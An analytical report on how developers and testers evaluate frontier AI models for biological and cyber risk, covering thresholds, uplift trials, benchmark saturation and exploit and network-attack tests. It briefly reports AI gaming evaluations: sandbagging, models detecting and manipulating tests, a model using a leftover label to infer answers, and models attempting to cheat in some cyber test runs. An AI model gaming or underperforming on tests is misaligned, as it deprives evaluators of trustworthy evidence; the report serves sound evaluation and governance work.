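The standard error covers mistakes in both directions, but weak elicitation only causes underestimates, because testers who give a model poor tools or too little time will find it less capable than a determined attacker would. OpenAI therefore treats every result as a lower bound on the capability people may eventually get from a model. Elicitation techniques also improve after release, so a model can become more dangerous while its weights stay the same. Anthropic allowed some margin for this in its 2025 assessments but admitted that the effect was very hard to estimate.

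In the worked example, suppose that poor elicitation takes 12 points off every score. The model at 86 now scores 74, so the developer rules the threshold out. It makes its announcement only with the model at 94, two intervals later than with good elicitation. Halving the standard error delays the announcement further, because it makes the developer more confident in scores that are still too low. The model at 94 scores 82, below the new limit of 83.8, so the developer doesn't make the announcement until the model at 102, which has already passed the threshold.

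Ordinary technical problems can have the same effect. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, was partway through assessing ChatGPT agent when the system apparently changed. It stopped working through long chains of searches and began answering after one short burst of reasoning. On some tests it then scored below an older model, o3. Those scores were weak evidence of what the system could do when it worked properly.

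A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeating a test does not solve this problem if the model holds back every time. If OpenAI found sandbagging, it would either look for a test method that overcomes it or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability. Anthropic warned in its July 2026 policy that AI systems may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

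Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, casts more doubt on a decision that the model is below a threshold than on a decision that it has reached one. A model that lacks an ability cannot easily pass a difficult test of it. But scores can also be too high. ChatGPT agent, for example, could look up some answers online, so OpenAI flagged the tests where this might have happened and left browsing out of some comparisons.

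### Two decisions in 2025

Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), its basic set of safeguards. The stricter ASL-3 includes separate AI models that monitor requests and answers in real time and block help with biological weapons. It also protects the model weights better against thieves who do not work for a state. The relevant threshold was an earlier version of Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, and this version also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

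Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect when it launched Claude Opus 4, but had made most of the decision earlier, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold that ASL-2 safeguards were sufficient, but it had shown some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger safeguards even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start finding their faults.

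Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside red-teamers told Anthropic that the model performed "qualitatively differently" from any they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, but it did not conclude that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. It said it might remove or adjust the new safeguards if further study showed that the model had not. It did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, had improved less and stayed under ASL-2.

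The red-teamers' remark is the best evidence here of a jump in capability, but it includes no description of the difference. Testers who see only some of a company's models may also mistake several ordinary improvements for one large one. Anthropic's decision did not depend on a jump, because the company had planned the safeguards before it had the results.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. It described the threshold as the ability to meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this. It reasoned that earlier models had been on the cusp of High and that the new one was slightly better. Each recent gain might look minor by itself, but OpenAI believed that together such gains could carry a model over the threshold.

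The experts it consulted were divided between concern and reassurance, often about the same system. Seven specialists in biological safety and security each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They saw a substantial potential benefit for graduate students and for researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment, and that some of the system's mistakes could delay even a semi-experienced person by months. Another group found that the system gave no significant help in designing new weapons that were both feasible and dangerous, and rated none of their sessions as Critical.

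An outside review of the system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, found that the system performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI treated the new system as High but had not done so for o3, even though their scores differed little, as with the models at 70 and 78 in the worked example. The comparison with o3 may understate the change, because SecureBio reported some qualitatively new abilities that came from the system's skill at finding and combining many sources. OpenAI justified its decision by citing gradual improvement and caution.

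When OpenAI released GPT-5, it again treated the model's reasoning version as High in biology while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic described its "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where it still could not show whether the risk was low or high. It had supported a large trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, but those results were also ambiguous, and developers release more powerful models before such a study ends.

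That last problem would remain even if a trial gave a clear answer. Suppose the developer in the worked example starts a trial, with a standard error of 5, on the model at 86 and gets the result two intervals later. The trial shows with 95 per cent confidence that the model is below about 94, and so has not reached the threshold. By then the developer has replaced that model with one at 102, and still has to guess whether the new one has reached the threshold.

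Doubt also arose outside biology. In the same month, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, but added a caveat about how confidently it could rule that threshold out.

One reply is that a threshold is meant to prompt action before the danger is certain. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, conceded in remarks quoted by Fortune (2025) that the company could not say for sure whether ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but he thought that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's decision as the kind of precaution that new technologies require.

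The reply is a convincing defence of the safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy had warned of a "substantial period" in which the company might be unable to rule out a threshold even though no model was demonstrably close to it. When that period came, the rule worked as intended, and Anthropic reported that it had implemented ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. If Anthropic had needed conclusive evidence before acting, Opus 4 would have had the older safeguards.

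The reply is less useful for Anthropic's other aim of using thresholds to persuade competitors and governments to act. A company can accept extra expense because it cannot rule out a danger, but it is harder to ask a government to restrict a whole industry for the same reason. Anthropic found that its internal uncertainty weakened its public case.

Precaution is also easier when the safeguards are less demanding. ASL-3 required moderately more computing and blocked some legitimate questions by mistake. The safeguards for higher thresholds could be far more demanding, and Anthropic doubted that it could provide some of them alone, including protection against the most capable state hackers. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical for Astra in 2026, precaution therefore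 meant a much larger burden than it had for ChatGPT agent. A larger burden raises $c$ in the earlier inequality, so $p$ has to be higher before safeguards are worthwhile. A developer may then reasonably ask for stronger evidence at the higher thresholds, but it also has more to gain from finding the evidence insufficient. According to GovAI, this was one of the justifications for rewriting Anthropic's policy, since the prospect of very demanding safeguards or even a pause gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold.

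## What biology tests show across model generations

Biology was the first domain in which Anthropic and OpenAI acted as though a model had reached a threshold, and it has a long record of tests. Some of these are written tests that compare a model's score with experts' scores, and developers can repeat them with every release. The rest of the evidence comes from uplift trials with human participants, which are slow and rare.

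### Planning trials

Early studies found little uplift. In January 2024, OpenAI published a randomised study of 100 participants working with or without GPT-4, which found at most a small benefit. RAND, an American research institute, published a study the same year in which teams played attackers. AI CERTs' *OpenAI Evaluations Strengthen AI Biological Safety Governance*, an article from a training company, describes RAND's result as minimal help beyond the open internet. Participants in both studies planned and looked things up but did no laboratory work.

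Anthropic later ran its own planning trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

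Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 includes these trials in the evidence that left the company unable to rule out that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, call the uplift notable but the groups extremely small. Suppose plans are scored from 0 to 100 and people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With nine people in each group, the standard error of the difference between groups is $20\sqrt{2/9} \approx 9.4$ points, so the 95 per cent margin is about 20 points either way. If a new model really added 10 points, such a trial would probably miss it, and might by chance show a gain of 25.

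Anthropic later ran a different trial, in which participants wrote a virology protocol and graders counted its critical failures. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), gives averages of 5.6 critical failures with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Participants made 35 per cent fewer critical failures with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6, which looks like a large step, but 23 per cent fewer than with the older Opus 4.5. In another trial of Mythos Preview, which used catastrophic scenarios, graders found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed.

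By then Anthropic already treated its models as able to help with known weapons, and was asking whether they had reached its threshold for novel ones. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below the same threshold "with some uncertainty". According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, the consensus was that the new model resembled Mythos 5 in biology, able to do most steps but with narrow gaps. Some thought it had reached the level of a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody thought it was a world-leading expert. Over several releases, Anthropic therefore became less confident that its models were below the threshold, though no single model clearly crossed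 it.

### Models against experts on written questions

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks about problems in laboratory work. Each question describes a situation and offers four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI uses 31 per cent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, as an indicative threshold for its High capability level.

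Anthropic reported that Claude went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year. Scores have continued to rise since. *Section 2* puts Opus 4.6 at 48.3 per cent and Mythos Preview at 57.4. SecureBio measured 53.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in summer 2026, and 57.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September. The leading models now score more than twice the experts' average.

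All-or-nothing scoring makes that lead look larger than it would on a finer measure, an effect Schaeffer and colleagues described. Suppose every question has six statements and errors are independent. Someone who judges 78 per cent of statements correctly then gets about 22 per cent of questions right, because $0.78^6 \approx 0.22$. At 91 per cent of statements, the score is about 57 per cent. A 13-point improvement on single statements therefore becomes a gain of about 35 points on the test.

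Two of OpenAI's system cards from 2026 allow a closer comparison between neighbouring models. The first three tests in the table below appear in both OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The last two appear only in the Astra card, which gives results for both models:

| Test | Level it informs | Indicative threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
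| Correcting errors in published protocols | High | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | High | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| Predicting how well altered viral shells assemble | Critical | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Predicting the effect of changes to a protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Predicting virus–host interactions | Critical | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

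The figures in brackets count every refusal as a correct answer, which OpenAI does to get a cautious upper bound. Astra refused more often than earlier models, so some of its adjusted scores rose sharply. OpenAI attributes most of that rise to safety training and little of it to greater ability.

Astra's score on a 60-question test of hands-on knowledge depends heavily on how refusals are counted. It scored 63.3 per cent, or 38 questions, and 90 per cent, or 54 questions, when OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct. This means it refused or evaded 16 questions and got 6 wrong. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent. GPT-5.4, released several models earlier, scored 83.8 per cent with refusals counted as correct. Depending on the method, Astra is well below GPT-5.4, slightly above it or clearly above it. With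 60 questions, a score near 85 per cent also has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

Scores on SecureBio's other tests don't rise steadily either. On World-Class Biology, which covers knowledge that only a few specialists have, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about nine points higher than GPT-5.5. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes this as the model's largest improvement. Astra then scored six points lower than Sol. On a test about human pathogens, Sol scored 66.5 per cent and Astra 65.9.

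Comparisons can also mislead when a test's contents change but its name stays the same. One of SecureBio's tests asks a model to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. In July, a version of Sol without refusals recovered 85 per cent of the original tools' performance. In September, SecureBio gave Sol and Astra the same six tasks, and Sol scored 69 per cent and Astra 83 per cent. That is a gain of 14 points, but comparing Astra's score with Sol's July score would wrongly suggest that progress had stopped.

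### When a test stops rising

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that further improvement no longer changes their scores. Suppose a test's questions are spread evenly in difficulty between 40 and 80 on an ability scale, and a model answers every question below its own level correctly. Models at 50, 60, 70 and 80 then score 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. Models at 90 and 100 also score 100 per cent, although each is another 10 points more able. If one answer in ten in the official key is wrong, scores level off at about 90 per cent instead, and an evaluator may not realise that the test is saturated.

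Once a test is saturated, small differences in score are mostly noise. GPT-5.6 models scored below GPT-5.5 on the hands-on knowledge test and on the test with unpublished protocols, and OpenAI thought saturation and chance might explain both results. By September it was considering retiring both tests, which supplied two of the three results that put Astra above OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a low bar, but not whether ability is now rising slowly, quickly or in a leap.

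Developers respond by writing harder tests, but a new test has no past results for comparison. For Astra, OpenAI introduced three new tests of Critical capability and retired two old ones. It said thresholds for the new tests were difficult to set, and it relied mainly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Anthropic has also changed its tests. Its newest automated test for its novel-weapons threshold dates from May 2026, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. When only a few models have been run on such a test, nobody can tell whether a higher score is a jump in capability or the normal rate of improvement.

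In one of the tests it retired, OpenAI tried to set the threshold at the point where a qualitative change was most likely. It reasoned that this would come once each step of a project succeeded fairly often, since errors build up over many steps. Models had to pick the one protein in five that would bind to a target, and the threshold was 30 per cent. Sol scored 7.6 per cent and Astra zero, so no model came near enough to the threshold to test this reasoning. OpenAI also found that early versions of a model had used a label left in the test's software to work out how many correct answers to expect.

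### Novices at a computer

The two most detailed human studies reached very different results with models of about the same age. Zhang and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and design problems, usually one each, with time limits of up to 13 hours.

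Participants with models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The controls had the ordinary internet with its AI search features turned off. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight question sets and beat experts on three of the four sets that experts took, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

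| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 points | 4.0 |
| A coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 points | 4.7 |
| A long virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

The design problem is an exception. The researchers gave every participant the scientific paper that contained the key method, so nobody had to find it, and the control group did about as well as the group with models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper left little for the models to add, though they also report a mistake in the instructions for this task. If they are right, much of a model's value to a novice may lie in finding the right source.

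The study's tasks were more varied than its participants. The written results come from ten people, so they are limited evidence about novices in general, however many questions each person answered. Some participants had also tested language models before, so they may have been better than most novices at getting help from them.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices on hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

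Participants tried five tasks that used harmless materials and together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but gave no instructions. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The group with AI access could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

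The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people with models and five without achieved it.

| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
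| DNA assembly | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5%) | 5 (7%) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in cell culture comes closest, and it is significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. In that group, 80 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 63 per cent of those without. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

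The secondary results point the same way. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people with models completed the step than people without. After seeing the data, they also fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks. With it, they estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is about 86 per cent. A modest benefit is the best reading of these results, but the data are also compatible with no benefit and with more than a doubling of the chance of success.

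The trial was too small for the success rates observed. Its designers had expected 19 per cent of controls and 40 per cent of people with models to complete the core tasks. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the same kind of calculation the designers used, a trial in which 6.6 per cent of controls succeeded would need about 350 people in each group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubled success rate.

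### Why the two studies differ

Model age explains little of the gap, because both studies relied mainly on models from the first half of 2025. If anything, the laboratory participants had newer models, with access to Claude Opus 4 from the first day and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Only 11 per cent of participants in the computer study used Opus 4.

The type of task explains more of the difference in results. On a written question, a novice can copy a model's answer without understanding it, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the procedure, notice when something looks wrong and work out why. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, possibly because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by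 reading instructions.

Users in both studies failed to get all the useful information the models could provide. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2 per cent, while novices with models scored 25.3 per cent, apparently because they rejected or spoiled correct answers. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of failing cells is an obvious thing to ask about. Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier users did better at cell culture, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out an advantage.

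The models were also at fault, because they often proposed incorrect sequences and materials in the DNA assembly task. Novices usually had no way to spot these errors, though an expert might have. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the controls, but they requested the correct ones no sooner.

The endpoints differ as well. The computer study gives credit for each question, while the main outcome in the laboratory required three separate successes from the same person. Even within one laboratory task, the choice of endpoint can reverse the result. In DNA assembly, 29 per cent of people with models and 24 per cent of controls made at least one nearly correct product. Full success required two perfect products, which 16 per cent of people with models and 18 per cent of controls achieved. Both differences could easily be chance, but a developer that had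 chosen only one of these endpoints in advance would have reported a direction of effect that depended on its choice.

### Large ratios and small differences

In the laboratory trial, the task that models appear to have helped with most depends on whether results are ranked by ratio or by difference. RNA measurement has the highest ratio, 1.58, but the difference is only 3.8 points, or three people. Cell culture has the largest difference, 13.6 points, but a lower ratio, 1.25.

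The headline figure from the computer study needs particular care, because 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is about 3.5 times as high and a difference of 12 points. If the odds ratio stayed the same, its practical meaning would still change with the starting rate:

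| Accuracy without models | Accuracy with models, at an odds ratio of 4.16 | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 4.1 | 0.3 points |
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 | 13 points |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 | 31 points |

Once someone has estimated how many people will attempt a task, the absolute increase in the success rate matters more for a danger threshold than the ratio. If 1,000 people attempt a task at which one in 1,000 would normally succeed, quadrupling the success rate produces three more successes. If one in ten would normally succeed, it produces 300 more. Readers therefore can't judge the danger of a fourfold uplift unless the developer also gives the starting rate.

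Ratios can also make steady gains look like a jump. Suppose successive models raise a success rate from 1 to 3, 5, 7 and 9 per cent. Each step adds two points, but the first triples the rate and the last raises it by less than a third, so the series looks like one breakthrough followed by a slowdown when it is reported as ratios.

### Trials that end after the models have changed

The laboratory trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so they had little time to use either. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, when Anthropic was releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra followed within the next seven months. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

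The delay is hard to avoid, because novices need weeks to learn laboratory skills and researchers need months to recruit them and analyse the results. A larger trial with adequate statistical power would probably take even longer. But an old trial can become more useful if researchers repeat it with newer models, the same tasks and a new control group. Comparing the two trials would show how much uplift had changed between generations, which a single trial of any size cannot do.

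In the meantime, developers rely on written tests to judge their newest models. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology in September 2026, fourteen months after it first treated a model as High. It called the decision precautionary and said further laboratory studies might change it.

### The record around the 2025 decisions

Models passed the markers on the biology tests on different dates, or not at all. If the High threshold marked a jump in capability, several tests should have moved together in July 2025, when OpenAI first applied its safeguards for High to ChatGPT agent. By then, models had already passed the average human score on the virology test. On the hands-on knowledge test, no model beat the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent, though *ChatGPT Agent* reports that all the models tested were already above the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63 per cent. Later models passed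 80 per cent only in scores that count refusals as correct. On the test with published protocols, even Astra was still below OpenAI's marker of 54 per cent more than a year later.

In one test from that release, SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent ten questions from World-Class Biology, and it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong and that depended on a thorough search of the literature, so a new model with better search was bound to do well on them. The apparent leap is decent evidence of a new skill at finding obscure facts, but weak evidence of a general jump in biology.

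Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is harder to check, because groups of eight to ten people are too small to distinguish a jump from an ordinary improvement. The red-teamers who reported a qualitative change may have noticed something that the tests did not detect. Claude's scores on the Virology Capabilities Test quickly overtook those of experts, but a fast rise over a year doesn't show that any one model made a jump.

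In September 2026, versions of Astra became the first models SecureBio had tested to produce usable protein designs within one task's time and computing limits. This may mark a jump in capability, but a steady gain in speed could also turn failure into success under a fixed time limit. Astra still fell short on all four of OpenAI's current tests for Critical, and OpenAI kept its biological rating at High.

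The laboratory trial ran in the summer when the two developers had just introduced their stricter safeguards, and it used models of that generation. The interval around its pooled estimate runs from a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many. This is too wide to confirm or rule out that the models of mid-2025 gave novices meaningful help.

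## What cyber tests show across model generations

Cyber tests can come much closer to measuring the actual harm than biology tests can. A model that breaks into a copy of a real program on an isolated computer has done much of what an attacker would do, and software can check whether it succeeded. Evaluators can repeat the same test on each new model because they don't need to recruit novices and wait eight weeks.

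The simplest tests are puzzles with a planted weakness. Exploit-development benchmarks are more realistic because the model has to build an exploit, a working attack, for a known flaw in real software. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out dozens of steps in order. In the most realistic tests, experts give a model current, well-protected software and see whether it can find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers do not know about.

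### Puzzles and time horizons

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model has to exploit a security weakness to read hidden text called the flag. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of Cybench, a public set of these puzzles, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The next year, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in elite competitions for people, and it outperformed 93 per cent of the human competitors in one of the hardest.

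A longer record comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. It grades its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them, typically ten years or more for the expert level. No model could solve an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI has since published AISI's results for two OpenAI models, 85 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 95 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with margins of 10 to 12 points. OpenAI also compiled 63 puzzles that one of its earlier models rarely solved. Sol solved 96.7 per cent of them, and OpenAI retired the set before it assessed Astra.

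Because models solve nearly all of these puzzles, AISI also estimates time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. At a success rate of 80 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of less than threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 followed in April 2026, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* placed them substantially above both trends.

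AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break from the old trend or the start of a faster one. It also had trouble measuring how far above the old trend they were, because only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so a model that could handle week-long tasks would have scored about the same.

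The trend also depends on how many tokens a model may use. AISI allows 2.5 million per task in this series so that it can compare old and new models, but new models gain more from a higher limit. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million lifted the time horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 and made the trend for the past year's models about 60 per cent steeper. At that steeper rate, a time horizon that had been doubling every 4.7 months would double every 2.9 months. The April models beat the older trend under the same limit as every other model, but a different limit would have changed both that trend and the size of their lead.

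An earlier change, in how well models use extra tokens, may have been just as important. Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely improved results, because models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the offensive abilities of AI systems, found that recent models can benefit from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. An attacker can therefore get more out of the same model by spending more money. A puzzle series with a low token limit would show little of this change.

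### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Each model received a description of the flaw and the developers' fix for it. It then had three attempts, each of up to 300 rounds of thinking and acting. Lee and Brumley did not record a single pass or fail. They checked for 16 separate achievements, which they grouped into five stages. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each of four models took to a given stage, with the final stage counted only when the model ran code of its choice:

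| Stage | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the faulty code | 40 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 5 | 24 | 27 | 37 |
| Gains limited control inside V8's protective barrier | 0 | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| Gets past the barrier | 0 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Runs code of its choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The earlier rows show that other models were already partway to writing exploits, although the last row alone would suggest that the ability first appeared with Mythos Preview. When Schaeffer and colleagues used a finer measure, the leaps in arithmetic disappeared, but here a wide gap remains, with 35 flaws against 13 at the third stage. More time would probably not have closed it. The weaker models stalled with very different amounts of their budget left, which would be odd if they had only needed more rounds.

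However, this gap is between models that existed at the same time, not between successive generations. Mythos Preview also cost about $204 per attempt, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5. That summer, GPT-5.6 Sol matched Mythos Preview on the benchmark with roughly a third of the output tokens, SecurityWeek reported. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, compared leading US models with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The US models used 20 of the 41 flaws to run code of their choice, while Kimi K3 could not do so with any of them, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

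### Whole attacks on simulated networks

One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network. A full attack has 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to complete control, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. The earliest results come from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models and found that each generation beat the last given the same number of tokens.

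| Model | Date | Average steps with 10 million tokens | Average steps with 100 million tokens | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | – | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 9.8 | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | – | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | – | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | – | – | 6 of 10 |
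| GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer 2026 | – | – | 7 of 10 |

AISI gives three complete attacks for GPT-5.5, while OpenAI's later account of AISI's testing gives two.

The average number of steps completed rises fairly steadily, but the share of attempts that complete the whole attack goes from zero to more than half within a few months. Part of the difference arises because an attack counts as complete only if all 32 steps succeed. If every step succeeded independently with the same probability $q$, a model would complete the attack with probability $q^{32}$, which is about 3 per cent when $q$ is 90 per cent, 30 per cent when $q$ is 96.3 per cent, and 70 per cent when $q$ is 98.9 per cent. This is only a rough guide because real steps differ in difficulty, but a small gain in reliability can turn rare success into regular success. An attacker who needs control of the whole network would benefit from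 that sudden rise even if the underlying skill improved smoothly.

The token limit also affects the results. No model that AISI tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no successes.

A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The best models of early 2026 averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and the first version of Mythos Preview failed to finish. The later version finished in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that an update to an existing model can bring a large gain, which developers could miss if they schedule their full assessments around new releases.

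These results do not show that models can defeat an alert defender. The ranges have no security staff responding to attacks, and the model starts with network access and faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested models on more realistic networks in June, found that their performance still varied greatly from run to run and that they left warning signs when defences were active. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had said in March that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

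Some test successes may also come from cheating. AISI found that Sol tried to cheat in 12 per cent of its cyber test runs and GPT-5.5 in 15 per cent.

### How OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026. Its assessment of Sol that summer included an open-ended test on hardened software, which is widely used software with strong modern protections. Sol researched for days at a time while people supervised and redirected the work. It found credible flaws and sometimes gained partial control but never produced a complete exploit. Its main weakness was judging which leads deserved more effort. OpenAI counted the result as evidence that Sol was High but not Critical.

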